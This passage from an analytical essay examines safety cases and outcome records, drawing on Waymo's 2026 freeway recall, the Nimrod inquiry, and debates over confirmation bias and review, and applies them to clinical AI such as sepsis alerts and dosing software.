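An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, supports the general finding. The IIHS counted crashes in four cities from 2021 to 2024. According to Carrier Management (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the true reduction between about 60% and 76%.

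In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways. The trouble had begun in April, when six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported these events to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

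The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped them nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 cars, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix for how they handle closed lanes.

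The 11 Waymo incidents support the criticism that averages can miss serious risks. Waymo says that none of them caused a collision or an injury, so they add nothing to the crash rate. Yet a car travelling at speed among road workers could kill several of them. Even if the incidents were independent, the absence of a collision would be compatible with a true collision risk of nearly one in four per incident. In fact, several cars sometimes made the same mistake at the same place, so the incidents were not independent and the evidence that the risk is low is even weaker.

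The crash rate can also hide differences between cities and road types. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that in the IIHS study the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. In an earlier edition of its figures, Waymo used human crash rates on surface streets as the benchmark, so that comparison provides little evidence about freeways.

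Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw definite conclusions from the record. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on an earlier recall, describes a car that slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covered the software in use between releases on 20 August and 5 November 2025. The fault arrived with the August release, so miles driven before then could not have revealed it. On the figures above, human drivers would have a serious crash about every 4.7 million miles. By the rule of three, each new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it does no worse.

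The case for the outcome record is also strong. It reflects what happened on real roads, including hazards that nobody had listed, and it covers a mileage that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical to reach in pre-release testing. No written argument could establish that a fleet had avoided some 840 injury crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said of the IIHS study that people should judge this technology by data from millions of miles rather than by an isolated incident or a viral video.

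A rough calculation supports Adkins. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. If a ride averages five miles, the fleet drove about 14 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, and at its usual rate would have avoided about 45 injury crashes. Even if each of the 11 closed-lane incidents had a one-in-four chance of causing a collision, together they would have caused about three. People also drive into closed lanes, and a fair comparison would need to count how often.

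Neither Waymo's safety review nor the crash rate prevented these incidents. The company had a method for building a safety case and a set of release criteria, but it still put cars on freeways, where they drove through cones, and then approved a remedy that failed. According to its recall report, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards. A perfect detector would have removed only the first cause. AMLAS has the same limit, because it assumes that engineers have already identified the right requirements for the whole vehicle.

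The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they support different decisions. The crash record is very good evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars reduces injuries on the roads the record covers, and banning the whole fleet because of the closed lanes would be perverse. But the DMV was deciding only about freeways. Waymo could keep most of the benefit by staying on city streets, so the overall average did not justify exposing road workers to a known fault.

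Counting closed-lane incidents gave the regulator a reason to act before anyone was hurt. In UL 4600's terms, this count is a safety performance indicator for the claim that the cars keep out of construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The company therefore cannot rely on its 270 million miles alone and has to make a specific argument, with evidence, about this one hazard.

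### What carries over to medicine

Defined operating conditions are the easiest part of other industries' safety cases to copy. Developers of driverless cars specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive, and Waymo could withdraw from freeways without closing its city service. A hospital could restrict the sepsis alert to adult wards and to patients who already have a blood count. Some conditions that matter in a hospital are harder for software to detect, such as too few nurses on a ward or an unrecorded illness. The hospital also has to treat patients outside these limits, so it needs a plan to care for them without the AI.

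Medicine has much less exposure data than driving. Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, but adverse event reports on medical AI don't include how many times the software was used. Vendors could supply that number, because their software can log every score it produces. Harms are harder to count, because a missed diagnosis is harder to notice than a crash. Even counting crashes takes judgement. IIHS estimated that only 22% of the 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough for a person to report to the police.

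Waymo owns its fleet and writes its own software, and in June 2026 it updated every car capable of driverless operation within 13 days. By contrast, many hospitals kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after the second came out. The vendor controls the model, the hospital chooses the threshold, and a clinician decides what to do about each alert. Britain's Act makes one company responsible for a car's driving, but a law that held only the vendor responsible for a sepsis alert would ignore the hospital and the clinician, who also determine whether it works. The National Commission recommended a more realistic solution, contracts that assign each control to the manufacturer or the hospital.

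The main difference between medicine and driving is that patients are already ill. Most taxi passengers would arrive unhurt no matter who drove, so an injury is a sign that something went wrong. A patient with sepsis may die despite perfect care, and a hospital cannot tell from the death alone whether the alert contributed. Comparing death rates between hospitals would mostly reflect how sick their patients were. Medicine can address this problem better than the car industry can, because researchers can randomise patients, as they did in the Swedish breast screening trial, whereas Waymo's 82% figure depends on choosing a fair comparison group of human drivers.

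Switching off a clinical AI system can also be unsafe, because the patients are still ill. If it may be unsafe for a robotaxi to keep driving, it can often pull over, and its passengers can find another way home. A hospital that switches off a sepsis alert of doubtful reliability avoids the false alarms but also loses the true ones, including some for patients whom nobody else would have noticed in time. The alert's safety case therefore has to compare the risk of using it with the risk of going without it.

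## Whether safety cases make systems safer

Advocates of safety cases ask what a good test score shows about harm to patients, and the same question applies to safety cases. *Safety Cases*, a 2020 review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, found almost no research on whether systems with a safety case injure fewer people than similar systems without one. All three work at the University of York, where engineers developed much of the method, so they had no obvious motive to reach that conclusion. They call the evidence weak and warn that safety cases face "a crisis of legitimacy" unless it improves. Most of what is known comes from accident inquiries, interviews and the opinions of engineers.

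### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames three organisations. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The fire hazard, H73, was among them. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did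 not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. During this work, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and nobody took the warning seriously enough.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This was a poor argument from a performance record. The manufacturer had fitted the permanent equipment for refuelling in mid-air, the most likely source of the fuel, only in about 1989, and the RAF had begun flying the aircraft much harder in the late 1990s. The early years of the record therefore covered an aircraft that lacked this permanent equipment and was flown less hard. A safety case should have exposed this mistake, but the people who wrote it had made the same one.

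Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is plausible, since H73 was already on the list and needed only a proper assessment, but the judgement was made in hindsight, when everyone knew which hazard mattered. The accident establishes more firmly that a bad safety case can be worse than none, because people who might have worried about the aircraft believed that someone had checked it.

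*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech to nuclear engineers, listed twelve faults of military safety cases in general. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents to justify their fees. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as originally designed rather than in their current state. Auditors checked compliance with the process, not whether the argument was right. The Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, yet nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. A hospital would repeat that mistake if it bought in a safety case for its sepsis alert without consulting the ward nurses.

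Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them in a different form. The armed forces and their regulator, rather than contractors, would write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each aircraft type would have one short document and one list of risks. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start from what might go wrong instead of assuming the aircraft was safe. The MOD rejected that idea, according to Feakins and colleagues. The government did set up an independent regulator for military flying, which Defence Equipment & Support, the MOD's purchasing arm, counts among the review's most significant results.

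Few of these criticisms were new. Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for oil platforms after Piper Alpha, heard similar ones a decade later while investigating the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses described safety cases written by outsiders to satisfy the regulations, and auditors who followed paper trails without checking what was happening on the railway. In 2008 Tim Kelly of York, who had done much to develop GSN, listed seven traps in "Are Safety Cases Working?". One was the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a known fault because redesign would cost too much. Another was the diagram that claims all hazards are acceptably controlled but refers the reader to a hazard log where the evidence is less clear-cut. Since the same faults appear on railways and in military aircraft, they are probably common failings of safety cases rather than the result of one contractor's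 incompetence.

Haddon-Cave and the York engineers also warned against reconstructing a safety case long after a system's design is finished. Feakins and colleagues similarly complain that safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly justify a finished model at release instead of guiding its development. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, think instead that the older practice needs new templates, because developers discover what such models can do only after training them.

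### The dispute over confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) after advising the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending that the United States adopt them. She later summarised the objections in a thread titled *NYTimes* on a safety engineers' mailing list (Leveson, 2014).

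Leveson's main objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a regulator who reads their argument starts from the same assumption. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. The Nimrod team's belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" fits this description. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) observes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's.

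Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator lists the steps and the developer follows them. She thinks this avoids confirmation bias because the developer does not choose which evidence to present. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, asked why the people who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from the bias too. They probably do, since no list of required steps caught Boeing's mistaken assumption about 737 MAX pilots. Prescription also doesn't establish whether the required steps suit the product. Andrew Rae of York pointed out that a safety case is supposed to answer that question.

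The objection about resources is harder to answer. A regulator who receives a different argument from every company needs staff who can judge all of them. Leveson counted about 100 Norwegian officials, all with postgraduate training or the equivalent, doing audit and compliance work for 105 offshore installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. Leveson expected that if the United States adopted safety cases without hiring more people, officials would end up approving whatever sounded good. Leveson added that some American companies seemed to favour safety cases because they hoped to escape rigorous standards.

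Peter Wilkinson's reply, *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, defends safety cases. He regulated North Sea oil platforms for ten years and helped develop the British rules, so he is an expert but not neutral. He accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each safety case so rigorously.

That is a good defence of offshore regulation but a weak defence of safety cases in English hospitals, where probably no outsider reads the document, let alone argues with it. On Wilkinson's own account, the part of the system that counters the bias is largely missing there.

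Critics and supporters of safety cases have both cited accident records, with little success. Leveson notes that American civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases, and wrote in 2011 that offshore oil had "much higher accident rates" with them. Wilkinson answers that the offshore claim has no source and does not match the published North Sea data. Submarines are also a poor comparison, because one navy runs a few classes of nearly identical boats, while almost every oil platform is different. Leveson elsewhere calls it "dicey at best" to connect countries' accident rates to their methods of regulation. This is right, and it applies to the aviation example as much as to boasts about Britain's safety record.

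### What researchers have measured

Wilkinson agrees that rigorous studies are scarce and relies on one review, which the consultancy Vectra wrote for the British safety regulator in 2003. The review found good support for the idea that preparing a safety case helped offshore companies identify and control hazards. Some had never examined their operations systematically before. Views on safety culture were mixed though generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered perceived benefits, and people who have spent months preparing a safety case may be inclined to think it was worthwhile.

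NASA funded research on assurance cases, the wider class that includes safety cases. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve examples of assurance cases used in various fields. In 2017 the same researchers asked what it means for an assurance case to "work". They drew seven claims from the literature and interviews, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, make responsibilities clearer and offer an efficient route to certification. None of the seven claims is about accidents. Habli and colleagues note that the interviews were self-reports and that the literature contained very little systematic research.

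In health care, Mark Sujan and others, with funding from the Health Foundation, asked in 2016 whether hospitals should write safety cases and looked to other industries for lessons. They too noted the lack of empirical evaluation. England's rules for health IT ought to be a good source of evidence because so many suppliers and hospitals have to follow them, but the views of NHS England's focus groups cannot show how many hazards the safety cases uncovered or whether they prevented harm to any patient.

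Habli and colleagues give several reasons for the gap in evidence. Companies keep their safety cases secret, few will pay to assure the same system twice, and major accidents are too rare to measure safety by. They also say that hardly any safety activity has good evidence behind it. This is fair, and it also applies to clinical studies, since the American recall records gave only weak evidence that they prevent recalls. A trial such as MASAI can show that a screening product works, but nobody has shown that hospitals are safer when regulators require trials.

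The York researchers sketch a study that could do better. Engineers would assure aircraft software with either a full GSN safety case, a hazard log alone, or the documents that the aviation software standard requires. The researchers would first measure how well the engineers understood how the software could contribute to an accident, and then count safety events caused by software over five years. Their suggested hypotheses include that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for a familiar braking system but would reduce safety events for an aircraft that taxis by itself. They are unsure whether industry would fund such a study.

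A trial in hospitals might be more practical. Suppose that hospitals installing the same AI tool average two serious incidents each during the study, and that a well-made safety case would halve that number. About 23 hospitals with such a safety case and 23 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If incidents were ten times rarer, the trial would need about 230 hospitals in each group, far more than England could supply. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the hospitals are otherwise alike. Hospitals record harm from software badly, so the larger figure is probably more realistic. Researchers could instead count the hazards that each hospital found and the safeguards it changed before patients were exposed. This would not prove that fewer patients were hurt, but a safety case that changes nothing before installation is unlikely to prevent harm afterwards.

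### Looking for reasons to doubt

If the main danger is that authors look only for support, one remedy is to make them look for objections too. The current GSN standard has symbols for recording objections, or "defeaters". According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), it recognises two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is an argument against a claim, and an *undercutting* defeater is a further fact that challenges the argument for it. A related method, eliminative argumentation, also covers doubts about the evidence and treats confidence as growing when authors remove doubts.

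Most clinical AI relies on the claim that clinicians will catch its errors. For example, a hospital might be about to install software that recommends drug doses, with a safety case based on the claim that doctors will stop at least 90% of dangerous recommendations. The evidence for this claim might be a training session in which doctors stopped 19 out of 20 planted overdoses.

| Reason for doubt | What it attacks | Possible answer |
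|---|---|---|
| In the simulated ward at Imperial College, doctors stopped only 83% of unsafe doses themselves | The claim | Have a pharmacist confirm unusual doses |
| A result of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 75% | The evidence | Plant 200 errors; if doctors stop 190, the true rate is very likely above 90% |
| The doctors expected errors, whereas a real one may come once a month | The step from evidence to claim | Test doctors during ordinary shifts |

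The last doubt is the most serious, because more data from training sessions would not resolve it. Airports have a similar problem, since luggage screeners hardly ever see a real weapon. They insert false images of weapons among the real X-rays. A hospital could likewise plant an occasional dangerous dose, as long as the software cancelled it if the doctor accepted it. Doctors might resent the test, and some would waste time on it at a bad moment. The planted errors would also make doctors more alert, which is a benefit if the hospital keeps planting them but makes the measurement unreliable if it later stops.

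Suppose the software makes 40 dangerous recommendations a year. If doctors stop 90% of them, four reach patients, but if doctors miss 58%, as the Kenyan clinicians did, 23 do. A hospital that took doubts about doctors' vigilance seriously might have ordinary software block any dose above a fixed limit. If the limit stopped 30 of the 40 and doctors missed 58% of the rest, about six would reach patients. Safety cases most plausibly make people safer in this way, when an objection leads to a change in the design.

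None of this works if a safety case includes only the objections its writers can answer. Eliminative argumentation can record progress as the number of doubts removed, such as two out of three. This does not mean the claim has a 67% probability of being true, and a hospital could improve its score by identifying fewer doubts.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call for stricter safety cases. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. They examine whether a case's logic is sound, how probable its claims are, whether people have actively tried to defeat its argument, and what risks remain.

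One way Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. This is easy to apply in a hospital. Doctors who really stop 90% of planted overdoses in a training session are about 13 times as likely to score exactly 19 out of 20 as doctors who stop 75%, so that score is useful evidence, at least about how doctors behave in training. But if the hospital has a written policy that doctors must check every dose, it would have the same policy whether they stopped 90% of the errors or half of them, so the policy is no evidence that they stop 90%. Many safety cases probably contain a good deal of material like that policy.

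NASA researchers who examined proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results. Someone who distrusts the final figure can still use the comparison above to discard worthless evidence.

### Who checks the argument

Authors are badly placed to find their own mistakes, so nearly everyone in this dispute wants independent review. In Kelly's four-step method, which the GSN standard adopted, reviewers work out what the argument is, check that its notation is correct, check that it states enough to be judged, and only then try to defeat it. The first step can take most of the effort. Yu and colleagues mention that a safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may end up commenting on the presentation instead,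 and QinetiQ did not read the reports at all.

Little is known about how well reviewers find flaws in safety cases. In 2014, Rae proposed experiments to find out which errors reviewers miss, whether an explicit argument helps them, and how easily they can be primed to believe that a system is safe. The experiments would cost less than a study of accidents. Researchers could plant known flaws in a set of safety cases, then give half of the reviewers the argument and the other half only the evidence. If the reviewers with the argument found fewer flaws, Leveson's worry would be justified, and the main claim for safety cases, that writing the argument down helps others to challenge it, would be in doubt.

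Language models could take over some of the reading. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from them, and had four models review assurance cases from health care, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, then GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found and described some real problems, but they sometimes invented others or gave advice too general to use, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the study's scoring is a more lasting limitation. It measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, but not what share of the real flaws each model found, which a hospital would need to know before relying on a model.

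*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, including 14 on assurance cases and defeaters. Nine of the 14 mainly tested prompts, and three were discussion papers. Across the wider field, studies repeatedly found that models missed rare hazards and produced generic or duplicate entries. Many studies also used published examples, which the models may have seen in training. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on unpublished medical devices, comparing the results with an expert analysis, and having an expert accept or reject everything a model produces.

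Such a reviewer is a kind of diagnostic test and needs to be measured like one. If a safety case has 200 steps, four of them flawed, a model that flags 75% of the flawed steps and 10% of the sound ones would find three flaws and raise about 20 false alarms. That is between six and seven false alarms for every true one, about the same as the sepsis alert at Tufts. A human reviewer with a week could easily check the 23 flagged steps, and finding three real flaws would be worth the time. But the model would miss the fourth flaw, and a reviewer who trusted the model might no longer look for it. Even someone who thinks safety cases should replace performance metrics would therefore need those metrics to evaluate the model.

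### Simpler alternatives

In 2010, Alan Wassyng and colleagues questioned the use of safety cases and proposed that regulators instead write detailed standards for each kind of product. For software that reads mammograms, a standard could name the set of images, the minimum sensitivity for each type of cancer and the scanners to include. Every manufacturer would face the same test, and inspectors would not need to follow a new argument for each product. But regulators would have to know in advance what to put in the standard. That is realistic for mammogram software, after years of similar products, but much less so for a chatbot that advises clinicians on anything a patient may bring up.

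Reporting guidelines are less demanding still. DECIDE-AI (Vasey et al., 2022) is a checklist of 17 AI-specific and 10 general items for early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. Researchers who follow it describe who used the system and how, what errors occurred, and how they looked for harm to patients. This covers much of what a score leaves out, and it adds little work because the researchers only have to describe a study they are already doing.

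A study of the dosing software reported in this way would show that doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, if the researchers had measured this. But it would not require anyone to decide whether 83% is enough, or to explain why doctors elsewhere would do as well. A hospital could add both with a hazard log and a page of reasoning. This would make a small safety case, probably a better one than the hundreds of pages that Haddon-Cave complained about.

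Reporting guidelines of this kind have slightly better evidence behind them than safety cases do, but the evidence supports a more modest claim. A Cochrane review of CONSORT, an older checklist for randomised trials, found that journals endorsing it published more complete reports, though many still left out important details. More complete reports make it easier to spot a dangerous product, but they don't show that fewer patients come to harm.

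The choice between a standard test and a full safety case can vary by product. Habli and colleagues describe the McDermid Square, a rule of thumb from British defence that calls for more extensive argument and evidence, and more independent review, as the problem and the solution become less familiar. By that rule, a new version of an established mammogram reader might need only a standard test and an honest report, while a language model that recommends treatment would need a full safety case and a reviewer from outside the hospital. England's current standards set the same basic requirements for both.
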